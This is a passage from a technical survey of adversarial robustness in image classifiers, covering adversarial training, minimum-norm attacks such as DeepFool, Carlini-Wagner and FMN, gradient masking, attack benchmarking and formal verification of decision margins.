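| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 89.39% | 73.76% | 50.15% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 90.05% | 82.20% | 52.38% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

This training lowers clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point on MNIST, by between 8 and 16 points on CIFAR-10, and by 18 points on ImageNet. The researchers did not tune the training for performance, so better results were possible with the same architectures. The ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues lost only 4.5 points on CIFAR-10. Under perturbations of ℓ2 length 1, their ordinary network failed on every image, whereas the networks in the table still classified about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. These accuracies under attack are upper limits.

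Even after adversarial training, many margins remained smaller than the budget. For the DenseNet, the difference between 82.90% and 54.86% means that at least 28% of the test images were classified correctly but had a margin below 1.

Adversarial training also changed the boundary in directions that the training perturbations hardly touched. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies throughout training, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small shifts in the training images hide some features from the network, which then stops using them. The result fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues better than a similar boundary with deeper dimples. It doesn't refute the dimpled model, however, because that model doesn't specify how deep the dimples should be at each frequency.

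A similar argument applies to tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in directions of low variation, so that the shortest perturbations stay closer to the image manifold. In its experiments, training with stronger attacks reduced the distance between adversarial examples and their projections onto the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also expect this reduction, because deep dimples make the route along the manifold relatively shorter, so the result does not favor either explanation.

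Training with perturbations in one norm can also increase margins in another. Mickisch and colleagues trained with ℓ∞ perturbations and found that the average ℓ2 margins grew on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They note that earlier studies found little transfer between norms, so this may not hold for harder datasets.

### Flattening the network's response

Adversarial training tends to flatten the boundary, as Paiton and colleagues confirmed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked in 2019, in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, whether flattening could produce robustness by itself. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, which grows with the change in the loss gradient over a short step h in a direction v:

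$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hv) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

If the loss were linear near the image, the gradient would not change and the penalty would be zero.

A short calculation shows why low curvature helps. Let g be the length of the gradient of F at the image, and suppose that F bends downwards at a rate of at most c in every direction. A perturbation of length r can then reduce F by at most $gr + cr^2/2$, so the input margin is at least

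$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2cF(x)} - g}{c}.$$

With F(x) = 1 and g = 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.33 for c = 12, 0.5 for c = 4, and approaches 1 as c approaches zero. Reducing the curvature from 12 to almost zero nearly triples the distance in this example without changing the score or the slope at the image. The training penalty provides no such guarantee, because it measures the curvature over one short step and in one direction at a time. Other methods train a network so that its margin can be proved. Flatness alone doesn't ensure a large margin either, since Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers have no curvature but could have tiny margins.

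### A budget for each image

Adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, although some images are closer than others to images of a different class. Suppose ε is 1. This is too large for two images from different classes that are 1.2 apart, because no boundary can be more than 0.6 from both. Their permitted perturbations overlap, and training assigns both labels to the points in the overlap. The network can classify more of one image's perturbations correctly only by misclassifying more of the other's, and it may misclassify one of the images itself. The same ε is too small for two images from different classes that are 6 apart. Each could be 3 from the boundary, but permitted perturbations stop crossing the boundary once that distance exceeds 1.

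Mickisch and colleagues found that during adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, the boundary stayed fairly far from correctly classified images but kept approaching misclassified ones. They interpret this as a compromise between two aims in the loss, since moving the boundary past a misclassified image improves accuracy, and keeping it away from the others improves robustness.

MMA training, a method by Ding and colleagues, maximises the margins directly instead of using the same perturbation budget for every image. It searches for the nearest boundary point of each correctly classified image and lowers the loss there. This raises F at that point, which, by the formula at the start of this section, moves the boundary away from the image. The perturbation used in training is as long as the image's current margin, up to a maximum that keeps images with large margins from dominating. The method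 uses the ordinary loss for misclassified images, since a larger distance from the boundary would place them deeper in the wrong region.

Moving the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated the speed of the boundary relative to each image and found that adversarial training increased some small margins while reducing others. Their method prioritizes the images with the smallest margins. Like MMA, it needs an estimate of the nearest boundary point for each image while the boundary is still moving. If the search misses a closer point, the training step moves the wrong part of the boundary, and the true margin may not grow.

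## Searching for the smallest perturbation

Training that maximises margins needs the nearest boundary point of each image, and so does any measurement of a deep network's input margin. For an image x, the task is to find

$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{such that } x + r \text{ has a different label and } 0 \le x + r \le 1,$$

where the second condition applies to every pixel value. Any r that meets both conditions gives only an upper limit on the input margin. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, compare an attack to a search for software bugs, where finding nothing does not prove that the program is correct.

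A curved boundary can have many points that are closer to the image than the boundary points around them, while another part of the boundary may be much closer. Most attacks follow gradients, which describe only the slope at the current point, so an attack can stop at one of these points with no sign that a smaller perturbation exists.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the method used to compute many of the distances in the studies of curvature and training above. The method treats the network as linear around the current input, uses the distance formula for a flat boundary to estimate where the boundary is, moves the input there, and repeats.

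With several classes, each step starts by choosing a border. Write $F_j$ for the logit of the image's own class minus the logit of class j. At the current point $x_k$, the estimated ℓ2 distance to the border with class j is $|F_j(x_k)| / \|\nabla F_j(x_k)\|$. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimate and takes the step

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{F_j(x_k)}{\|\nabla F_j(x_k)\|^2}\, \nabla F_j(x_k).$$

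The attack stops as soon as the label changes, according to the summary of the method in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018).

Suppose that along a line leading away from the image, $F(t) = 1 - t + 0.2t^2$, where t is the distance travelled. At the image, F is 1 and its slope is −1, so the linear formula puts the boundary at t = 1. F is still 0.2 there, and the slope has flattened to −0.6, so the next step adds 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The successive estimates are 1, 1.33 and 1.381, approaching the true crossing at 1.382. Each estimate falls short, so a practical version of the method has to go a little further to change the label.

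If we replace 0.2t² with 0.3t², the line never meets the boundary, because F falls only to 0.17, at t = 1.67, and then rises again. The first linear estimate is still 1, but the next two are 1.75 and −1.63, and the last is on the opposite side of the image. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which the steps do converge to a boundary point. Roughly, there must be a boundary point close to the image, and the gradient around the image must never become too short or change too quickly.

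### From a boundary point to the nearest one

The search has to find the nearest point on the decision boundary, not just any point on it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues check DeepFool's results against both properties.

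The smallest perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there, but DeepFool's perturbations often meet neither condition. DeepFool stops at the first point with a new label, which may already be some way past the boundary. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, the success rate dropped sharply only when the perturbations were shortened to about 90% of their original length, whereas exact minima would have failed with any shortening. DeepFool also adds up steps taken along different gradients, so the total may not point along the final gradient. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point should be 1, but it was 0.89 for the small LeNet, 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a WideResNet.

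These cosines overestimate the extra length. On a flat boundary, a cosine of 0.21 would mean the perturbation was nearly five times as long as necessary, but the corrected attack reduced the median length on the same WideResNet by a factor of about three, from 0.26 to 0.09. The gradient can change direction abruptly close to the boundary, especially in a ReLU network, and the limits on pixel values can keep even the smallest perturbation from being perpendicular to the boundary.

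SuperDeepFool adds one operation. Let r be the perturbation that DeepFool has found and w the gradient of F at its end point. The attack treats the boundary as a flat plane through that point, perpendicular to w, and moves to the point of the plane nearest the image:

$$x + \frac{r \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

The new perturbation has length $\|r\|$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between r and w, so it is never longer than r. But the real boundary is curved, so the new point may not have crossed it. The attack therefore runs DeepFool again from that point and alternates between the two operations.

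In two dimensions, suppose the boundary lies $1 + 0.25s^2$ ahead of the image at a sideways distance $s$. Its nearest point is straight ahead, at distance 1. A search that reaches the boundary at $s = 1$ is 1.60 from the image. The projection then moves it to a point 0.6 ahead and 0.3 to the other side. One DeepFool step from there returns it almost exactly to the boundary, at a distance of 1.04 from the image, and another round reduces the distance to 1.01.

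On CIFAR-10, DeepFool alone found perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 0.15, using 14 gradient calculations per image. Repeatedly running DeepFool until the label changed and then projecting once reduced the median to 0.10, with 32 calculations. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step reduced it only to 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections undo progress towards the boundary. Even with projections, the attack can miss the nearest boundary point, because the perturbation to a point that is only locally nearest also meets the boundary at a right angle.

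### A price on distance

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine the two aims of an attack in a single quantity. For a chosen wrong class j, their ℓ2 attack uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; \max_{k \neq j} f_k(x+r) - f_j(x+r)\Big).$$

The second term measures how far class j is from having the highest logit, and it is zero once class j has it. The constant c sets the weight of misclassification relative to distance. Attacking every wrong class separately and keeping the shortest perturbation gives an estimate of the input margin.

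On a line where F(t) = 1 − t, the attack minimises $t^2 + c \cdot \max(0, 1-t)$. If c is below 2, the minimum lies at t = c/2, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 2 or more, the minimum lies on the boundary at t = 1.

In this example, setting c to 50 gives the same minimum as setting it to 2. In a deep network, a large c makes the first steps mostly follow the direction that lowers the second term fastest, with little weight on distance, and the search can end at a poor local minimum. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer.

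Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation's length was within 5% of the length for the best c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%. In their comparison of loss functions, they searched for c in 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for each image and target class.

The attack must also produce a valid image. It optimises a new variable v, with $x + r = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh v + 1)$, which keeps every pixel value within the permitted range. Rounding to the 256 levels of an image file can undo a very small perturbation. When it does, a second search adjusts one pixel value at a time until the label changes again.

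The choice of misclassification term strongly affects the length of the perturbation found. Carlini and Wagner compared seven terms, each with three ways of enforcing the pixel range, and report a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. In one of these comparisons on MNIST, the term in the formula above gave an average length of 2.18, while a term that asks for a probability above 0.5 gave 6.52, although both succeeded on every image. A tester using the second term would have estimated the same network's margin to be about three times as large.

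Carlini and Wagner's averages include only successful attacks, which makes some of the comparisons misleading. Against the hardest target class, one probability-based term averaged 2.93 and the logit-based term 6.03, but the probability-based term succeeded on just 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones, while the logit-based term succeeded on all of them. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven terms, yet it never failed, and its averages were only about 20% to 35% above those of the best term.

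They attribute the poor results to the target probability being nearly flat around the original image. Along the path from an image to its adversarial version, the target logit rises almost linearly, so the target probability follows an S-shaped curve. They measured a slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image, compared with 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary.

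With the logit-based term, the attack found much shorter perturbations than DeepFool. The average ℓ2 length fell from 2.11 to 1.36 on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet.

### A budget that moves

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* does away with c. Its attack, FMN, keeps a budget ε that changes at every iteration, and alternates between updating the budget and updating the perturbation. Here F is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The update of ε depends on what the search has found so far:

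- If no perturbation has changed the label yet, FMN sets ε to the current length plus $F / \|\nabla F\|_q$, the linear estimate of the remaining distance in the dual norm.
- If the current perturbation changes the label, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and also keeps it from exceeding the shortest successful length so far.
- If an earlier perturbation changed the label but the current one does not, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ.

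The attack then moves the perturbation a set distance down the gradient of F, shortens it to length ε if it is longer, and clips the pixel values. The budget alternates between too small and large enough to cross the boundary, while the perturbation moves along the boundary. Both step sizes shrink during the search. On the line with $F(t) = 1 - t + 0.2t^2$, a γ of 0.05 makes ε vary between about 1.37 and 1.45, and a γ of 0.0001 keeps it within a few ten-thousandths of 1.382.

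FMN works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and it rarely needed more than 100 steps to bring the perturbation within 10% of its final length. It converges only to a local minimum. In the paper's tests, each attack ran 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, five attacks gave similar median perturbation lengths under ℓ2, from 0.61 to 0.67. Under ℓ1, the medians ranged from 3.04 for FMN to 4.79 for the FAB attack.

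On one robust MNIST network, the attacks found perturbations of very different sizes. The median ℓ1 length was 1.96 for FMN, 5.44 for a second attack and 109.4 for FAB. Under ℓ0, FMN changed a median of 5 values, and the only other attack compared changed 94. All of these are valid upper limits on the size of the smallest perturbation, but a report based on the weaker attacks would have greatly overestimated it.

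Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later compared several of these attacks on larger networks. The table gives median ℓ2 lengths:

| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FMN | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 | 1.17 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
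| Gradient calculations per image | 14–34 | 52,000–90,000 | 100–1,000 | 25–49 |

DeepFool's median perturbations on ImageNet were 3.4 times as large as SuperDeepFool's for the ordinary network but only 1.7 times as large for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore appeared to make the median margin 4.4 times as large when measured with DeepFool, but about nine times as large when measured with SuperDeepFool. A weak attack can distort comparisons between networks as well as the distances themselves. This strengthens the doubt about the shrinking margins that Mickisch and colleagues measured with DeepFool.

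### Gradient masking

In some networks, gradients become useless to an attack even though the decision boundary is not much farther from the input, a problem called gradient masking. The attack moves in unhelpful directions or barely moves, so it returns a large perturbation or none, which makes the margin look larger than it is.

Defensive distillation is the best-known case. The defender trains a network with all logits divided by a temperature T, often 100, before softmax turns them into probabilities. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and removes the division before deploying it. In early tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

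Carlini and Wagner traced this success to rounding. To produce confident probabilities after division by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger than normal. In their measurements, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Without the division, a logit margin that would have been 5 becomes 500. The probability of the runner-up class falls from about 0.7% to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it cannot move.

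Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary. Dividing them by T again, or using a loss based on logits, restores the gradient for several attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image of the distilled networks. The average perturbation length for the easiest target class was 1.7 on MNIST, compared with 1.36 for the ordinary network, and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.17. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 figure roughly doubled, so distillation may have moved the boundary a little, but far less than the early tests suggested. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and they could not explain why.

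The Carlini-Wagner attack, which exposed the weakness of distillation as a defense, can also fail. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried seven attacks on a robust MNIST network trained by interval bound propagation, a method that makes lower limits on the margin easier to prove. SuperDeepFool and ALMA fooled the network on every image, with median perturbation lengths of 1.37 and 1.26. DeepFool succeeded on 93.4% of images, with a median length of 5.31. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 4.63%, even with 90,000 gradient calculations per image. A tester who used only this attack would have concluded that more than 95% of the images had no adversarial perturbation of any size.

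The comparison doesn't establish why the attack failed there. The FMN paper suggests that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images in robust networks of this kind may be the cause, and proposes averaging the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the image. An attack's settings can also make a network look more robust than it is. FMN fooled the same network on 89% of images with 1,000 iterations but on only 68% with 100. For this reason, Mura and colleagues criticise the common practice of running attacks with default settings, and their version of FMN searches for the best loss, optimiser and step sizes for each network.

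### Robustness curves and the optimality index

A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d(x) for every test image, which is zero if the network already misclassifies the image. The robustness-perturbation curve ρ(ε) is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. It starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack produces a lower curve. The area under the full curve equals the average distance, because each image contributes to the curve's height from ε = 0 to ε = d(x).

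AttackBench uses these curves to grade attacks. It runs many attacks on the same network and keeps the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. These distances form the frontier, the lowest curve that the whole set of attacks can produce. Let ε* be the largest distance on the frontier, A the area under one attack's curve from 0 to ε*, and A* the area under the frontier. The attack's optimality index is

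$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon^* - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon^* - A^*}.$$

It equals 1 if the attack matches the frontier everywhere, and 0 if the attack finds nothing within ε*.

For example, four correctly classified images with frontier distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give ε* = 0.8 and A* = 0.5. An attack that returns 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.1 has an area of 0.525, because the last value is capped at 0.8. Its index is 0.275/0.3, or about 92%, and would be the same if the attack had failed completely on the last image.

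The index compares an attack with the best known attack, not with the true minimum. If the true distances in this example were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an attack that returned the frontier values would still score 100%, even though each of its distances was twice the true one. This can easily happen when attacks share a weakness. The FMN paper notes that many attacks are small variations on one technique and tend to fail together, and cites a defence against which projected-gradient attacks all failed in a similar way.

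*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench's results for 102 attacks on nine networks. Each attack had the same budget of queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. A few attacks stayed close to the frontier throughout. Results also depended on the software. APGD, a refined version of projected gradient descent, had an index of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

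### Combining attacks under a query budget

No single attack finds the shortest perturbation for every image, so testers combine several. They usually use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that measures robust accuracy at one chosen ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) replaces it with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks that estimate the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

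Scionis and colleagues use a pool of seven attacks, including FMN and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Most of the attacks can also restart from five random points, and all of them can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Running every variant would take a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure builds the ensemble. At each stage it gives extra queries to the attack that raises the average index most per query, until it reaches the limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm.

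The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 held-out defences. The reference ε is the usual budget for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences where the ensemble's index matched or beat AutoAttack's | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Defences where it matched or beat AutoAttack at the reference ε | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy at the reference ε, relative to AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

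Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The clearest gain is under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack at the reference ε on all 13 defences. On one ImageNet network with ε = 3, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the large ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial perturbations within the budget for nearly one image in twenty.

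Under ℓ∞, the norm that most benchmarks use, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the reference ε. It also needed fewer queries there, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per image. That number is higher for more robust networks, whereas a tester can fix an ensemble's query count in advance.

Comparing whole curves favours the ensembles in two ways. First, AutoAttack produces one point at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines, which can lie above AutoAttack's true curve. Second, the frontier is built from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, so an ensemble that ran every attack in full would score 100% by definition. Neither problem affects the results at the reference ε, where the ensembles' advantage is smaller.

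Whole curves are also useful because the ranking of two networks can depend on ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked the defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten moved by at least two under ℓ∞ on ImageNet. For example, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of 70.3%, and one trained against three norms at once had 58.9%. At larger budgets their curves cross, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its curve. Which of them is more robust depends on the perturbation sizes that matter to the user.

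The ranking of the networks also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the best overall curve under ℓ∞ ranked 13th of 20 under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to save queries. More queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one without further tests. This settles which network would rank higher in their benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the established network has larger margins, because its curve is also an upper limit and a better attack might lower it. The risk is greatest for networks with masked gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot evaluate such defences faithfully until they add gradient-free attacks.

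## Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

A failed attack doesn't rule out a smaller perturbation, but a complete verifier can. Given a network, an image and a value of ε, it returns either a perturbation within ε that changes the label or a proof that none exists. We can find the input margin to any precision by running the verifier repeatedly and narrowing the range of ε each time. This would take far too long for most networks in use, so researchers also have faster methods, which prove that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the label. That radius is usually smaller than the true margin.

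### Linear pieces

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Each combination of active and inactive units makes the whole network a linear function on one flat-sided region of the input space.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

$$F(x) = 2.5 - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

The image is at the origin, where F is 2.5, and we measure distance in ℓ∞. There are four combinations:

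| Active units | F in that region | ℓ∞ distance to F = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 1.25 |
| First only | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 1.25 |
| Second only | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 1.25 |
| Neither | 2.5 | never zero |

The smallest distance in the table is the input margin, 1.25. Each row is an easy linear problem, but the table for a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ rows, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

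*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that avoids most of these cases. It gives every ReLU unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It then uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to look for values that satisfy the linear part of the problem, without yet requiring each pair to satisfy the ReLU function. Next it repairs the pairs one by one. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when a pair keeps breaking.

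Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units but only five inputs. Reluplex proved several safety properties, as well as robustness around certain inputs, without having to split on many of the units. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

### Hardness in the worst case

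Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete in general to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. But no known algorithm finds such an input whenever one exists in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

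Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

Each clause has a value of 1 if at least one of its entries is true and 0 if none is, so the values add up to the number of clauses only when every clause is true. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

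Approximate answers can be hard as well. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, considered networks with one output and n hidden neurons, and asked for the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that makes the output positive. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this distance within a factor of

$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n,$$

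where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. (P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution.) In particular, no such algorithm can promise a lower limit that is always at least half, or a tenth, of the true distance.

The proof uses the set-cover problem. Suppose four towns need a fire station, and site A would serve towns 1 and 2, site B towns 3 and 4, and site C towns 2 and 3. The smallest set of sites that serves every town is A and B. The corresponding network has an input for each site and a hidden unit for each town, which computes the town's value with the same formula as the clause above. The output is positive only when all four towns have the value 1. The starting image is all zeros, and opening a site raises one input from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to the perturbation's ℓ1 length. The smallest perturbation made of such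 steps that makes the output positive therefore has length 2, the number of sites needed. Weng and colleagues add more hidden units to handle inputs between 0 and 1. Earlier work had shown that approximating set cover within this factor is hard, so approximating the size of the network's smallest adversarial perturbation within this factor is hard too.

These are worst-case results about all ReLU networks, including ones with weights chosen to encode a puzzle. They don't establish how long a particular trained network would take to verify, and they don't rule out fast algorithms that give good limits on the networks people train. Weng and colleagues' theorem covers only ℓ1, and it concerns growing n, so it does not set a factor for a network of any given size. Hardness of verification also doesn't protect a network, since an attack may still find a short perturbation in seconds.

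Changing the question can also make it easier. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, then replace ReLU with smooth activations and the fixed budget with a price on distance. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance. The attacker now maximises

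$$\ell(x + r) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|r\|_2^2.$$

If the penalty weight γ is larger than L, the penalty curves downward more strongly than the loss can curve upward, so the penalized loss has a single maximum and gradient ascent finds it. This guarantees a bound on the average loss when the data shift slightly, but it does not give a certified radius for any one image. The guarantee applies only to small shifts because larger ones require a smaller γ, and the penalized loss could then have several maxima.

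### Provably minimal adversarial examples

For a small enough network, a verifier can find the smallest adversarial perturbation and show how much larger an attack's perturbation was. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 97%.

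They took ten images and tried to turn each into all nine other digits, which made 90 tasks per network and norm. For each task they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to search for a smaller perturbation, halving the remaining range until it was below 0.001. Reluplex handled only ℓ∞ at the time, so for ℓ1 they rewrote each absolute value as $|r| = 2\max(0, r) - r$. This added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and made the search slower. They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained version of the network.

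The table covers the tasks that Reluplex finished:

| Network and norm | Tasks finished | Average attack length | Average true minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was close to optimal on average, although for the ordinary network under ℓ1, Reluplex finished only six tasks, too few for a conclusion. But in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's perturbation, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough to make the attack find it, while random initial steps hardly helped. If the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too. For example, on one image of a 9, the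 true minima were 21% to 47% shorter.

Carlini and colleagues used the same method to test whether adversarial training moves the boundary or only defeats current attacks. On the 35 ℓ∞ tasks that Reluplex finished for both networks, the average minimum perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a 4.2-fold increase. Because Reluplex proves these minimums, no future attack can overturn the result for those tasks. However, the minimum shrank on 7 of the 35 tasks, by an average of 12.8%.

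The 35 tasks are not a random sample, because for the ordinary network Reluplex tended to finish the tasks with short perturbations. Over all 90 tasks, the average length the attack found rose 3.5-fold, from 0.063 to 0.219. These lengths are only upper limits, but they suggest that the typical gain may be somewhat below 4.2.

Adversarial training also made verification easier, even though the distances to adversarial examples were larger. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network used its ReLU units more linearly. They counted how many units switched between active and inactive between the original input and the adversarial example, found no significant difference between the networks, and left the question open.

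### Lipschitz certificates

A lower limit on the margin doesn't require a search through linear pieces. It is enough to know how fast the network's output can change. Suppose that the list of logits f has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, so that

$$\|f(x + r) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|r\|_2$$

for every perturbation r. The difference F between the logits of classes i and j is the dot product of f with a vector that has +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so F changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|_2$. To reach the boundary, F has to fall from F(x) to zero. The closest call is with the runner-up class, which gives

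$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{logit margin at } x}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a logit margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant L = 10, no perturbation shorter than 0.21 can change the label. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so rescaling cannot increase the certified radius.

The Lipschitz constant L is hard to calculate exactly, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on it. For a fully connected layer, the ℓ2 constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it contributes a factor of 1.

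The product of the layer constants is usually far too large. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is the direction in which the previous layer produces its largest change, and no inactive unit blocks any of that change. In the network with two inputs, a change of 1 in ℓ∞ can raise either unit's input by 2, and the output adds the two units, so the product is 4. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is then 2.5/4, or 0.625, half the true margin of 1.25. But $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ cannot both rise by 2 when neither input changes by more than 1. In every linear piece, F falls by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and dividing 2.5 by this constant gives the true margin.

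The errors multiply with depth. If each of seven layers overstates the stretching by a factor of 3, the product is more than 2,000 times too large. Using a local Lipschitz constant, which only has to hold within a distance ε of the image, reduces this overestimate because many units cannot switch on or off within that distance. Any radius certified this way is valid only up to ε.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

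Bound propagation computes limits, layer by layer, on the value each unit can take under any permitted perturbation. If the final lower limit on F is positive for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the label.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the example with ε = 1 under ℓ∞, both units receive inputs between −2 and 2 and output values between 0 and 2, so F is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out an adversarial perturbation, even though the true minimum of F is 0.5.

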